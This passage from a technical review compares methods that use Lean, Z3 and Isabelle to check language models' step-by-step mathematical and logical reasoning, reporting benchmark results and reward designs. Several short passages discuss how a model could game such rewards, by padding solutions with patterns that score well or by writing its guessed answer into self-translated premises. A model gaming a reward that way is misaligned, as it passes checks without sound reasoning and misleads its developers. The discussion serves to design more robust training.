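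Liu and colleagues tested this by pairing ordinary reward models. With Llama 3.1 on MATH-500, the best pair reached 59.6% and Safe reached 60.0%, a difference of two problems in 500, which chance could easily produce. Safe's lead over the best pair was 0.7 points with Llama 3, 0.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with DeepSeek-Math. Safe led with all four models, which suggests that the verdicts add something the other scorers lack, but only the DeepSeek-Math gain is large enough to matter much in practice. The team also compared ways of combining the scores on Llama 3.1's MATH-500 solutions, which may make the method they chose look slightly better than it is.

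The extra accuracy takes a lot of computation. Each step took an average of 1.02 translation attempts and 6.97 proof attempts, or about eight calls to a language model. Checking five solutions of ten steps each would need about 400 calls. Lowering the limit from 16 proof attempts to eight reduces the average to 2.67 proof attempts and loses few proofs. Liu and colleagues put the total at four to eight times as many model calls as a PRM needs.

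A developer could instead use that computing to generate more solutions and score them with a model that takes less computing to run. Liu and colleagues found that careful checking was the better use of it for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. For the weaker Llama 3, whose solutions were often poor, generating more solutions could work as well or better.

They also doubt that the method is ready for reinforcement learning, because it requires so many model calls. With ten-step solutions, a GRPO group of 64 rollouts would need about 5,000 calls to check one problem once, and training repeats this for thousands of problems.

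### Hermes and checks during the solution

Choosing among sampled solutions can't help if all of them are wrong. Ospanov and colleagues designed Hermes to intervene while the solver is still working, so that Lean's results can change the rest of the solution. Hermes doesn't change the solver's weights.

The solver chooses which steps to check, but is under instructions to submit every critical step and any step that might contain an error. DeepSeek-V3.2 submitted an average of 5.5 steps per MATH problem and 10.4 per AIME problem. Checking only the chosen steps saves computation, but the solver may never submit a false step that it treats as obvious.

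If Lean refutes a step, Hermes prompts the solver to revise it. In one example, the solver tried to use arctan(x) = arccot(1/x) for every nonzero x. The identity holds for positive x, but it fails for negative x under the solver's definition of arccot. At x = −1, the two sides are −45° and 135°. After the check, the solver treated positive and negative x separately.

A "verification failure" means that either the translation failed or the proof search was inconclusive. The solver can then continue, try another approach or check the step itself.

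Ospanov and colleagues compared Hermes with several selectors, including Safe. They also tested a version of Safe with the newer translator and prover that Hermes uses. These are the average percentages of AIME 2025 problems solved over five runs:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | o3-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary solution | 18.7 | 71.3 | 48.0 | 49.3 |
| Majority vote among five | 20.0 | 64.7 | 48.0 | 58.7 |
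| Best of five, Skywork reward model | 30.7 | 72.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 |
| Best of five, Safe | 22.0 | 80.0 | 45.3 | 46.7 |
| Best of five, Safe with newer tools | 21.3 | 80.7 | 50.0 | 52.7 |
| One solution with Hermes | 28.0 | 84.0 | 66.7 | 74.7 |

Hermes did best with every solver except Qwen3-8B. Safe helped o3-mini considerably, but with both DeepSeek models it did worse than a single ordinary solution. Better tools raised its scores with those two models by about 5 to 6 points, which suggests that translation and proof failures had lowered them. On MATH-500, where most solvers already scored above 95%, Hermes scored 0.8 to 5.6 points higher than a single solution.

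All methods had a limit of 8,192 tokens per problem, including the prompt. This probably handicapped solvers that normally reason at length, so the gains could be smaller with a larger limit.

Hermes used about as many reasoning tokens as one ordinary solution, and a quarter to a sixth as many as methods that choose among five solutions. Most of that reduction comes from writing one solution instead of five. These counts exclude the translator and prover, but an estimate of total computing that includes them still puts Hermes close to a single solution and well below best-of-five. With Qwen3-8B, Safe with the newer tools and at least 20 samples outperformed Hermes, but used roughly 28 times as many tokens.

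Two tests suggest that the quality of the verdicts matters, though asking a model to pause and state each critical step clearly might improve its work even without Lean. With only Lean's built-in tactics to prove steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 93.0% on MATH-500, below the 95.6% it averages without Hermes. On HARDMath2, a set of difficult applied problems, the model solved 48 problems without Hermes and 64 with Hermes's standard settings, but only about 35 when the translator had one attempt per step. Unhelpful checks may use up the token limit or push the solver away from sound reasoning.

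Human experts judged 86% of the translated MATH steps faithful and 80% of the AIME steps. The prover found proofs for 87% of the formalised MATH steps and 76% of the AIME ones. These rates apply only to steps the solver selected for submission, so they don't measure how much of a whole solution was covered. Geometry was again a weak point, accounting for 16 of 50 unresolved MATH steps and 14 of 50 unresolved AIME steps.

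### From selection to training

Safe's results are evidence that step verdicts can help identify right answers, even when many individual verdicts are wrong. The results don't establish that a model trained on those verdicts would reason better.

One reason is that the solver in a selection experiment isn't trained to raise the checker's score. Safe's LSTM learns which verdict patterns accompany wrong answers when the solver writes normally. If its score became a training reward, the solver could learn to produce whatever patterns score well, for example by padding. The LSTM's training data contains no examples of such behaviour. Choosing the best of five ordinary solutions gives little opportunity for this kind of exploitation, whereas reinforcement learning reinforces it over many updates.

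Selection experiments also usually measure final answers, so even a perfect step checker would score no higher for choosing a sound solution over one whose errors cancel to give the right answer. Grading the chosen reasoning itself avoids this problem. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues do this when they use a verifier trained on Lean labels to choose among written proofs.

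## Reinforcement learning with a check on every step

Two experiments from 2026 come closest to reinforcement learning with a formal check on every written step. Both use logic puzzles that supply each premise in formal notation as well as in English. This removes most of the translation problem, so the experiments mainly test how step checks affect training when the checks are reliable.

### PRoSFI: full reward only if every step passes

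*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* introduces a method called PRoSFI. Here is a shortened version of one of its puzzles:

- h₁: If Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect.
- h₂: Hattie has moral courage.
- h₃: Everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles.

The model has to decide whether "Hattie does not gain community respect" is true or false. It reasons in English, then writes a summary in which each step has an identifier, a list of the premises and earlier steps it depends on, a conclusion in Lean's notation, and the name of a logical rule:

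| Identifier | Depends on | Conclusion | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | h₂, h₃ | stands_up_for_principles Hattie | Universal instantiation and modus ponens |
| h_goal_false | h₁, s1 | ¬(¬gains_community_respect Hattie) | Modus ponens |

The last step must match one of the answer options, in this case "false". A program turns each step into a small theorem, with the dependencies as hypotheses. Simple Lean tactics such as simp and aesop can usually prove these theorems, and the automatic provers Z3 and Prover9 usually can too. The model never has to write a proof. Each step may have at most four dependencies, which discourages large leaps.

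| Solution | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, every step proved | 1.0 |
| Right answer, at least one step not proved | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer in the correct format | 0.1 |
| Incorrect format | 0 |

Lean checks each step, but the reward is a single number for the whole solution. If nine of ten steps pass, all ten get the same advantage, including the one that failed.

The middle reward levels let training continue when no solution passes in full. If four of eight rollouts have right answers with an unproved step and four have wrong answers, the rewards are 0.3 and 0.1. GRPO converts these to advantages of +1 and −1, the same as with a plain outcome reward. If instead two rollouts pass in full, four have right answers with an unproved step, and two have wrong answers, the advantages are about +1.68, −0.37 and −0.95. So once the model can produce some fully proved solutions, training starts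 to discourage right answers with unproved steps.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 puzzles from ProverQA, a synthetic set with three levels of difficulty. They compared PRoSFI with an outcome reward and with a version in which the model wrote its own Lean proofs. The figures are percentages of solutions. A "sound" solution has a correct answer and valid reasoning, as judged by another language model, GPT-OSS-120B. The "Extra" set contains 128 new puzzles, harder than any in training.

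| Training | Hard: right | Hard: sound | Extra: right | Extra: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 91.3 | 22.0 | 87.0 | 11.9 |
| Model writes Lean proofs | 92.3 | 33.1 | 83.2 | 10.5 |
| PRoSFI | 93.0 | 76.1 | 91.9 | 56.1 |

Before training, the model got 46.0% of the hard puzzles right and 9.0% of its solutions were sound. Training with the outcome reward roughly doubled its accuracy, but about three-quarters of its right answers still came with flawed reasoning, compared with fewer than a fifth after training with PRoSFI.

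Many of the flaws would pass unnoticed in conversation. In one solution, the outcome-trained model reasoned that a person named Miracle was community-oriented, so not self-centred, and therefore selfless. The premises didn't support the last inference. In another, it concluded that someone who faced adversity and stayed motivated must have overcome the challenge.

The results were similar on Knights and Knaves, puzzles in which the solver must work out which characters are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. The team trained on puzzles with three to seven characters and tested on puzzles with two to eight. With eight characters, soundness rose from 47.9% under the outcome reward to 80.9% under PRoSFI, and accuracy rose from 94.3% to 97.4%. Across all puzzle sizes, PRoSFI raised soundness by 21 to 35 percentage points and changed accuracy by −0.5 to +3.4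 points.

### Why writing Lean directly failed

The version with Lean proofs used the same reward levels and training procedure as PRoSFI, but after its English reasoning the model had to write complete Lean proofs, not just the conclusion of each step. Only 13.8% of its outputs on the hard set and 4.4% on the Extra set earned the full reward. Most of the proofs that compiled were the single calls to simp described earlier.

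A model of this size rarely writes Lean that compiles, so GRPO had few successes to reinforce. The team reports that accuracy and soundness both fell below the outcome baseline, but their figures show this only on the Extra set. On the hard set, both were above it, though soundness was still far below PRoSFI's.

Qwen2.5-7B dates from 2024, and newer models write Lean much better. A stronger model would probably earn the full reward more often, but it could still do so with one-line proofs. PRoSFI avoids this by having the prover derive each stated conclusion from its stated dependencies.

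### How far to trust the soundness scores

PRoSFI's developers checked the judge by reading ten outputs from the outcome-trained model and ten from PRoSFI. They agreed with all the judge's verdicts on the outcome-trained model and found it slightly too strict on PRoSFI. Five of the ten PRoSFI outputs still contained an invalid deduction. Ten outputs are too few to contradict the 76.1% figure, but they show that serious errors remained.

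A solution can earn the full reward and still contain errors, because the prover checks only the formal summary, which may leave out a bad inference in the English reasoning above it. Even so, earning the full reward matched the judge's soundness verdicts much more closely than reaching the right answer did.

The prompts may also have favoured PRoSFI. Its prompt includes the formal premises and offers two answers, true and false. The outcome baseline's prompt, as printed in the appendix, includes the premises only in English. It also offers "uncertain" as a third answer, although the team had removed every puzzle with that answer. The main text describes the baseline's premises as formal, so it is unclear which prompt the team used. If it was the printed one, part of the gain in soundness could come from the difference in prompts.

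### PROOF-R1: credit for each step

In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang and colleagues use nearly the same output format but reward each step separately. Their method, PROOF-R1, requires the model to choose each step's rule from a list of eight. A final line links the last conclusion to an answer option.

To test a step, Z3 takes the formulas the step depends on, adds the negation of its conclusion, and checks whether these statements can all be true together. If they can't, the conclusion follows from the formulas. In the puzzle about Hattie, step s1 depends on the premises that she has moral courage and that everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles. Adding "Hattie does not stand up for her principles" creates a contradiction, so s1 is valid. If the statements can all be true together, Z3 has found a counterexample and the step is invalid. A failed Lean proof,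 by contrast, is usually inconclusive.

Only proved conclusions can support later steps. A step that cites a conclusion Z3 rejected also fails, even if the new inference is valid. This rule also prevents the model from using its own false claims to create contradictory hypotheses. If the puzzle's premises are consistent, so is everything derived from them.

Each step receives one of four rewards:

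| Result for the step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Incorrect format | 0 |
| Correct format, but the conclusion doesn't follow | 0.1 |
| The conclusion follows, but the named rule is wrong or the step is trivial | 0.3 |
| The step passes every check | 1.0 |

A step is trivial if it repeats an earlier conclusion, restates something it depends on, or would be true whatever the premises were. Trivial steps get a lower reward, which discourages padding.

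Some rules are harder to apply than others, so PROOF-R1 gives each rule its own baseline and subtracts it from the reward for each step that uses the rule. The baseline is based on a running average of the rule's recent rewards and stays between 0.3 and 0.7. After 100 training steps, these baselines predicted rewards with an average error of 0.18, compared with 0.24 for a single baseline across all rules.

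The model also receives credit for the final answer, but only on steps that the answer depends on. The full advantage for step t is

$$A_t = 3\,(R_t - b_{\text{rule}}) + m_t \, A_{\text{outcome}}$$

Here R_t is the step's reward, b_rule is the baseline for its rule, and A_outcome is the usual GRPO advantage for the final answer. A program traces the declared dependencies back from the answer and sets m_t to 1 for every step it reaches and 0 for the rest.

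### An example with an unused step

Suppose a puzzle gives six premises:

1. Mara has a key.
2. If Mara has a key, she can open the lab.
3. Mara works either days or nights, but not both.
4. Mara works days.
5. If Mara can open the lab, she has had safety training.
6. If Mara has had safety training, she may use the laser.

The question is whether Mara may use the laser. A model writes four valid steps and selects "true". Half the rollouts for this puzzle reach the right answer, so A_outcome is +1. The assumed baseline is 0.7 for inferences from an "if" statement and 0.5 for inferences from an "either/or" statement.

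| Step | Depends on | 3(R − b) | Outcome credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Mara can open the lab | Premises 1 and 2 | +0.9 | +1 | +1.9 |
| B. Mara does not work nights | Premises 3 and 4 | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| C. Mara has had safety training | Step A and premise 5 | +0.9 | +1 | +1.9 |
| D. Mara may use the laser | Step C and premise 6 | +0.9 | +1 | +1.9 |

The answer doesn't depend on step B, so B gets no outcome credit, but it still gets a positive advantage because it is valid and new. PROOF-R1 therefore removes only part of the incentive to pad, since a model could still gain from adding true deductions irrelevant to the question.

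Suppose step A instead claims that Mara cannot open the lab, while the rest stays the same. Z3 rejects A, so C and D fail as well. Each of the three gets a reward of 0.1, which contributes 3 × (0.1 − 0.7) = −1.8 to its total. The outcome credit for a right answer raises that total to −0.8. Step B keeps its +1.5 because it doesn't depend on A. PRoSFI would give the whole solution 0.3 and every step the same advantage. Kim and Yun's first-error propagation would penalise B because it comes after the error.

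PROOF-R1 spreads each step's advantage evenly over its tokens, so a long step has no more weight than a short one. Tokens outside the formal steps get no advantage. The English reasoning before the summary can therefore improve only as a side effect of training the model to write better formal steps.

### Results and ablations

Zhang and colleagues also trained on ProverQA. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the hard puzzles, as percentages. The answer column is an average over three attempts per puzzle, and the other two are calculated over individual steps. "Without step checks" and "without dependency-based credit" are versions of PROOF-R1 with one part removed.

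| Training | Right answers | Valid steps | Steps that follow their named rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 23.5 | 48.9 | 6.0 |
| PRoSFI, reimplemented | 38.6 | 47.8 | 8.3 |
| PROOF-R1 without step checks | 37.9 | 40.2 | 11.7 |
| PROOF-R1 without dependency-based credit | 41.4 | 44.2 | 16.7 |
| PROOF-R1 | 44.9 | 58.7 | 19.4 |

Each part helps, and combining them gives the best results on every measure. A model trained without step checks still outperforms one trained on the outcome reward by 14 points, which suggests that restricting credit to relevant steps can help even when nothing checks whether those steps are valid. But its steps are less often valid than the outcome-trained model's.

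The improvement in validity is smaller in other comparisons. On the hard puzzles, a model fine-tuned on verified example solutions, with no reinforcement learning, produced 57.6% valid steps, close to PROOF-R1's 58.7%, but only 30.8% of its answers were right. Across all three difficulty levels, PROOF-R1 raised the share of valid steps from 67.6% in the untrained model to 70.2%, while the share that followed their named rule rose from 18.9% to 41.2%.

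Qwen3-8B, the stronger model, got about 96% of the puzzles right with several of the methods. With PROOF-R1, 96.6% of its steps were valid and 94.4% followed the rule they named, compared with 95.1% and 89.3% for the best competing results. On the hard puzzles, removing the step checks reduced rule-following from 90.2% to 57.7% but accuracy only from 92.6% to 90.3%. Removing dependency-based credit instead reduced rule-following to 85.7% and accuracy to 89.6%.

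PROOF-R1 rewards rule-following and validity, so improvement on them is expected. Transfer to other puzzles is better evidence that the model learned something general. Without further training, the share of Qwen3-8B's steps that were valid rose from 64.5% to 82.6% on FOLIO, a set of human-written puzzles, and from 77.1% to 97.6% on ProofWriter. The model's accuracy rose by 2 points on FOLIO, which had only 51 test puzzles, and by 14 on ProofWriter. FOLIO also required types of inference that were absent from training.

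In practice, the model didn't pad its solutions. Qwen2.5-7B's responses averaged 355 tokens after PROOF-R1 training, almost the same as before. They averaged 836 tokens after training with the outcome reward and 646 after PRoSFI. Checking the steps added about 3% to training time compared with the outcome reward.

However, the training signals for right answers and valid steps partly work against each other. Zhang and colleagues measured the direction in which each signal would change the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, and in the last layer the two directions were 127 degrees apart. The combined update still moved almost every part of the network in a direction that helped both.

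### Testing the solver

A bug in Z3 or in how the team used it could reward invalid steps throughout training. Zhang and colleagues therefore used other software to recheck the steps in 6,129 solutions from the untrained model, the fine-tuned model and the PROOF-R1 model.

Z3 reached a definite verdict on 30,934 of 31,588 steps, or 98%. The rest had problems such as unreadable formulas or missing dependencies. A second solver, cvc5, agreed with every definite verdict. Isabelle, which used its own proof search and looked for counterexamples separately, confirmed all but two, which it left unresolved. GPT-5.5 reviewed 2,000 of the steps without seeing the solvers' results and agreed with them on 1,952 of the 1,957 that had a definite verdict.

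This is strong evidence that the verdicts are correct for the formulas Z3 received. It doesn't show whether those formulas match the English reasoning, because every checker, including GPT-5.5, worked from the same formulas.

### Why PRoSFI scores 93% in one study and 39% in the other

Models trained with PRoSFI solved 93.0% of hard ProverQA puzzles in the PRoSFI developers' experiment but only 38.6% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, though both used the same base model. The gap was even larger with the outcome reward, at 91.3% and 23.5%, so most of the difference must come from the experimental setup rather than PRoSFI's reward.

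| | PRoSFI's own experiment | PROOF-R1 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | True or false | True, false or uncertain |
| Passes through the training puzzles | About 80 | 3 |
| Solutions generated during training | About 490,000 | About 70,000 |
| Test puzzles, all three levels | 192 | 681 |

The figures for PRoSFI's training are based on the assumption that its batch size of 64 counts puzzles, not solutions. Random guessing would score 50% with two possible answers and 33% with three. "Uncertain" puzzles also add a different kind of difficulty, because the solver has to recognise that neither the claim nor its negation follows.

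The amount of training probably matters more. Zhang and colleagues generated about a seventh as many solutions and trained only a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of weights added to the model. PRoSFI's developers don't mention limiting training in this way. They also hadn't released their code, so Zhang and colleagues had to rebuild the method from its description.

The outcome-trained model scored 23.5%, worse than random guessing, so it is a weak baseline. Comparing PROOF-R1 (44.9%) with PRoSFI (38.6%) is fairer because both had the same training budget. That comparison doesn't show which method would do better if both were trained for as long as PRoSFI's developers trained their model.

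### When the model also translates the premises

Ali and colleagues, whose rule rewards only new deductions, give their models less help. The model reads the clues in English and writes the formal versions itself. Z3 then checks the steps against those clues. Like PRoSFI, the method gives one reward to the whole solution:

$$R = 0.15\,r_{\text{parsed}} + 0.10\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.60\,r_{\text{accuracy}} + (0.5 + 0.5\,r_{\text{accuracy}})\,r_{\text{process}}$$

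$$r_{\text{process}} = 0.40\,r_{\text{novel}} + 0.30\,r_{\text{consistency}} - 0.15\,r_{\text{contradiction}}$$

The process reward applies only if the translated clues are consistent. If each component runs from 0 to 1, a right answer with no process reward scores 0.85, while a wrong answer with the best possible process scores 0.60. A model therefore can't make up for a wrong answer with good steps.

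Ali and colleagues tested four models on three kinds of puzzle. In all 12 comparisons, their method was 5 to 16 percentage points more accurate than the best outcome-only training. When they removed the reward for new deductions from the training of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, its accuracy on ZebraLogic was 61.4% instead of 73.7%, and its correct solutions took an average of 35 steps instead of 22. Also removing the penalty for contradictions raised accuracy to 66.1%, so penalizing bad steps may do harm when useful steps aren't rewarded.

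These gains in accuracy are larger than PRoSFI's, possibly because there was more room to improve. Outcome-only training had already brought PRoSFI's base model above 90% on most of its tests, while Ali and colleagues' best outcome-only baselines ranged from 29% to 81%. Step checks may speed up a model's progress toward right answers but have less effect on accuracy once it has trained long enough with an outcome reward.

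Letting the model write the clues also creates a weakness. Z3 checks that the clues are consistent and lead to a single answer, but a wrong translation can meet both conditions. In principle, a model could write its guessed answer into the clues, and every deduction that agreed with the guess would then follow from them.

### From puzzles to ordinary mathematics

In these puzzles, the premises contain everything a step may use. In PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 they also supply the formal vocabulary, so a new conclusion mostly rearranges names already in them, such as "stands_up_for_principles". But a mathematical step such as "n² is even, so n is even" relies on facts about whole numbers that no premise lists. The translator has to choose definitions and types, and the prover may need a library such as Mathlib. A solver like Z3 can still handle some of the arithmetic, but many other steps would need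 Lean.

The checks would also settle a much smaller share of steps. Z3 settled 98% of the puzzle steps, while Safe proved at most 81% of the mathematical steps that needed a proof. PROOF-R1's rule that only proved conclusions can support later steps would magnify the effect of these failures. Suppose a solution has ten correct steps, each depending on the one before and each with an 81% chance of being proved. A single failure would block every later step, so on average only about 37% of the steps would get credit.

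No experiment published in 2026 appears to have used reinforcement learning with a Lean check on each written step of ordinary mathematics. Kim and Yun's use of Lean comes closest, but their models write only formal proofs, and they leave open how to design such detailed rewards for long written reasoning. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues work with ordinary written proofs but use Lean to produce labels for a learned verifier.

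## Training on reasoning that was checked or written with its checks

Developers can use formal checks in training without rewarding the model for each step. They can use the checks to choose or rewrite the solutions a model learns from, or let the model run checks and read the results while it works. PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 instead base rewards on the check results during reinforcement learning.

Checked solutions can serve as training data in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example solutions. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it receives pairs of solutions to the same problem and learns to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

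### Selecting solutions with Lean

In *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation*, Leang, Hong and colleagues (2025) used Lean to sort solutions to questions with no known answers. GPT-4o wrote the questions, modelled on GSM8K and MATH, and two versions of GPT-4o solved each one.

GPT-4o then translated each question into Lean and back into English, and the system dropped the question if the meaning had changed. GPT-4o also translated the solutions, and Lean checked their steps. If the code didn't run, GPT-4o received the error message and tried again, up to five times. With these retries, 87% of translations ran, up from 60%. Solutions that needed five attempts were nearly twice as long as those that needed one, so giving up after one failure would have biased the data towards short, easy problems.

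In a sample of 2,000 questions, 13.1% failed during translation into Lean, 10.0% failed the comparison with the original, and 5.4% failed when GPT-4o translated the solution. The other 71.5% received a verdict.

If Lean verified both solutions in a pair, the team used them as fine-tuning examples. If Lean verified one and rejected the other, the team used them as a preference pair. If Lean rejected both, the team discarded the question. This produced 2,562 fine-tuning examples and 473 preference pairs.

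A mathematics graduate solved 54 of the problems by hand to test the verdicts. Lean had passed 32 of the 35 correct solutions and 5 of the 19 wrong ones, so about one in seven of the solutions it passed was wrong. OpenAI's o1-mini, without Lean, passed 12 of 22 wrong solutions. The comparison is only rough because the totals of 19 and 22 wrong solutions should be equal, since both methods were applied to the same 54 cases.

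Training on this data usually helped a little. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 57.1% on AQUA (multiple-choice algebra) and from 44.0% to 46.0% on MATH-500. The older Llama 2 7B improved from 39.4% to 59.4% on simple word problems, but Mistral 7B got slightly worse on GSM8K and MATH-500. A comparison of training methods on GSM8K suggests where the gains came from:

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
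|---|---|
| None, with a prompt to reason step by step | 82.4 |
| Fine-tuning on all solutions | 82.2 |
| Fine-tuning on verified solutions only | 81.6 |
| Fine-tuning on rejected solutions only | 80.9 |
| Fine-tuning on all solutions, then preference pairs | 79.6 |
| Fine-tuning on verified solutions, then preference pairs | 83.8 |

Imitating verified solutions didn't improve the model. Accuracy rose only when the model also learned from the contrast between verified and rejected solutions. The full method averaged 83.6% over three runs, so the small gain is probably real. But Leang and colleagues did not train on pairs chosen another way, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing pairs with Lean works better than choosing them with a language model.

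### LogicReward: scoring steps to make preference pairs

A pass-or-fail rule discards much of what a checker finds. In *LogicReward*, Xu, Fei and colleagues (2025) instead scored each solution on its steps and its final answer. They took about 6,000 questions from eight datasets on logic and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from others. Qwen3-8B wrote five solutions to each question and GPT-4o wrote three.

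Each step names its premises and draws an inference. The premise score, P, measures how closely the named premises resemble those in the question, using the similarity of numerical representations of the sentences. For the logic score, L, a language model translates the step for Isabelle:

$$L = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if Isabelle proves the inference} \\ 0 & \text{if the translation is valid but the proof fails} \\ \bar{p} & \text{if the translation has invalid syntax} \end{cases}$$

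Here p̄ is the average probability that the language model assigned to the words of the inference. The solution's score gives equal weight to its n steps and its final answer:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P_t + L_t}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \text{Answer}$$

"Answer" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a solution has a right answer and two steps. The first step is perfect, and the second has a premise score of 0.8. The total then depends on what happens to the second inference:

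| Second inference | L | Solution's score |
|---|---|---|
| Isabelle proves it | 1 | 0.98 |
| Its translation has invalid syntax, and p̄ is 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Isabelle finds no proof | 0 | 0.85 |

A high-confidence step with a broken translation therefore scores almost as well as a proved one, while a true step that Isabelle can't prove scores as if it were false.

For each question, the highest-scoring solution is used as a fine-tuning example and as the preferred half of a DPO pair, with the lowest-scoring solution as the rejected half. A right answer always scores at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most 0.5, so when the eight solutions include both, the pair will usually contrast a right answer with a wrong one. The step scores then affect only which right solution and which wrong solution the pair contains. When all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the step scores alone determine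 the pair.

### Does supplying a premise repair the argument?

Everyday reasoning leaves out facts that a proof assistant needs. A reader knows that a dad is a father, but Isabelle treats the two words as unrelated. Xu and colleagues therefore ask a language model to add unstated assumptions to each step, which they call soft unification. If Isabelle still rejects a solution, the model revises the assumptions using the error messages until Isabelle accepts the reasoning or the attempts run out. The team did this for two solutions per question.

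In one of their examples, the premise is that a man gives a speech at a costume party, and the conclusion is that he is public speaking. The model first adds the assumption that anyone who gives a speech is speaking. Isabelle can't complete the proof, so the model changes the assumption to "if a man gives a speech, that means he is public speaking." Isabelle now accepts the step, but the new assumption contains nearly the whole inference.

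Adding the premise "if A, then B" makes any step from A to B valid. This is harmless when the premise is common knowledge, as it is here, but sometimes the missing premise is the mistake. In another example from the paper, legislators who steal government funds will be suspended, and a certain legislator was found guilty of doing so. The correct answer to whether she went to prison is "uncertain". In a flawed solution, the reasoning is that she did not go to prison because suspension isn't imprisonment. Adding "suspended legislators do not go to prison" would make that argument valid.

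The known answer offers some protection, because the repaired solution would still reach the wrong conclusion and score at most 0.5. Without known answers, the same solution could score close to 1. The premise score doesn't help, because it covers only the premises a step names, not the assumptions added later.

The repair is easier to defend for writing training data than for grading. The revised solution states its assumption, and a model trained on it may learn to do the same. But Isabelle then checks the revised argument rather than the original. Cornish and colleagues stress that a faithful translation must keep an invalid step invalid. Xu and colleagues found both invalid inferences and apparently sound ones that lacked a premise in the 300 solutions they examined, and their revision process treats both alike. It would be safer to have a separate judge decide whether each added assumption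 is true, without seeing the conclusion it is meant to support.

### What LogicReward improved

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on the selected data. These are their accuracies on five of the eight test sets, with the mean for all eight:

| Test set | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (logic puzzles) | 54.7 | 57.1 | 62.8 | 89.0 |
| ProverQA (logic puzzles) | 47.7 | 60.1 | 87.2 | 92.1 |
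| LogiQA (exam questions) | 50.5 | 56.0 | 67.9 | 63.2 |
| e-SNLI (everyday inference) | 47.3 | 62.1 | 63.5 | 65.3 |
| QASC (science questions) | 81.2 | 97.8 | 91.3 | 99.6 |
| Mean of all eight | 61.1 | 68.9 | 81.2 | 86.9 |

The means come from the individual results, because the averages printed in the paper don't match them. This affects the most useful comparison, in which the team trained Llama on solutions chosen by other scorers. LogicReward leads a learned reward model that scored each step by 5.4 points in the printed averages (71.4 to 66.0), but by only 1.6 points in the plain means (68.9 to 67.3).

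The ablations use the printed averages, so they are a rough guide at best. Removing Isabelle's score lowered the average by 8.9 points, and removing the premise score lowered it by 4.7. Choosing pairs with the largest difference in score gave an average about 4 points higher than choosing them by fixed thresholds. When the team removed known answers from every scoring method, LogicReward's lead over selection by word probability shrank from 7.1 points to 1, and its lead over the reward model shrank to 2. Formal checks seem to add less when developers have no answer labels, although that is when they need the checks most.

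The team also read 100 solutions with correct answers to check whether the reasoning was sound. The share with sound reasoning was 11 points higher than for Qwen3-8B and 25 points higher than for DeepSeek-R1-8B. Accuracy rose on tasks outside the training data, by 3 points on GSM8K and 13.6 on commonsense questions. Xu and colleagues suggest that learning to state assumptions helped on the commonsense questions.

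### FLV: reasoning with a solver in the loop

LogicReward checks solutions after a model has written them. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to write its own checks as it reasons. Their method, formal-logic verification (FLV), alternates between prose, Python code and the code's output. The code can use Z3 for logic and SymPy for algebra.

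One of their examples says that Alice scored higher than Bob, Charlie scored lower than Alice, and Diana scored higher than Charlie. A model reasoning in prose concludes that Diana beat Bob. A check of that conclusion could look like this:

```python
from z3 import *
alice, bob, charlie, diana = Ints("alice bob charlie diana")
s = Solver()
s.add(alice > bob, charlie < alice, diana > charlie)
s.add(Not(diana > bob))
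print("disproved" if s.check() == sat else "proved")
```

Z3 can find a counterexample, such as 4 for Alice, 3 for Bob, 2 for Diana and 1 for Charlie, so the program prints "disproved". The model receives this output and can revise its reasoning.

To create training examples, the team had DeepSeek-R1 write solutions in prose and kept those with right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 split each solution into modules, wrote code for each module and predicted what the code would print. A program then ran the code. If the real output matched the prediction, the module stayed as it was. Otherwise, another model judged whether the difference was minor, such as rounding or the order of items. If it was, a language model rewrote the prose to fit the real output. If not, the team discarded the example.

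In a batch of 9,162 solutions, about 60% matched completely, and about 85% were kept at the end of the process. The final set had 14,117 examples. Their prose agrees with the output partly because a model rewrote it to agree. A match shows only that Claude correctly predicted the output of its own code, and that code may not test the claim in the prose.

### The pilot: steps that a solver disproved

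Before building FLV, Cao and colleagues ran formal checks on ordinary written reasoning. The checks disproved 39.3% of steps in solutions with right answers and 52.4% in solutions with wrong answers. The team took this as evidence that models often reach right answers through bad logic.

The paper and its appendices don't explain how the team separated reasoning errors from translation errors. The paper does acknowledge that faulty translations can produce incorrect feedback, especially for ambiguous or commonsense text.

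The 39.3% figure is also hard to reconcile with human annotation. If each step independently had a 39.3% chance of being wrong, only 8% of five-step solutions would be free of errors. *ProcessBench*'s annotators, who checked other models' solutions to other problems, found no error in 48% to 96% of solutions with right answers, depending on the problems' difficulty. Wrong steps may cluster in a few solutions, but translation errors probably account for many of the disproved steps. The 13-point gap between right-answer and wrong-answer solutions is more informative, if translation errors are about equally common in both.

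### A reward with no term for a verified step

After fine-tuning, the team trained the model with GRPO on 3,525 hard problems. A response in the correct format receives this reward:

$$R = 1 - 0.005\,u - 0.5\,\max(c - 3,\, 0) + \begin{cases} 3 - 0.04\,d & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -3 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here u is the number of undefined tags (up to 200), c is the number of times the model runs code, and d is the difference in length between its answer and the reference answer (up to 10). Responses with serious faults, such as endless repetition, get a large fixed penalty instead.

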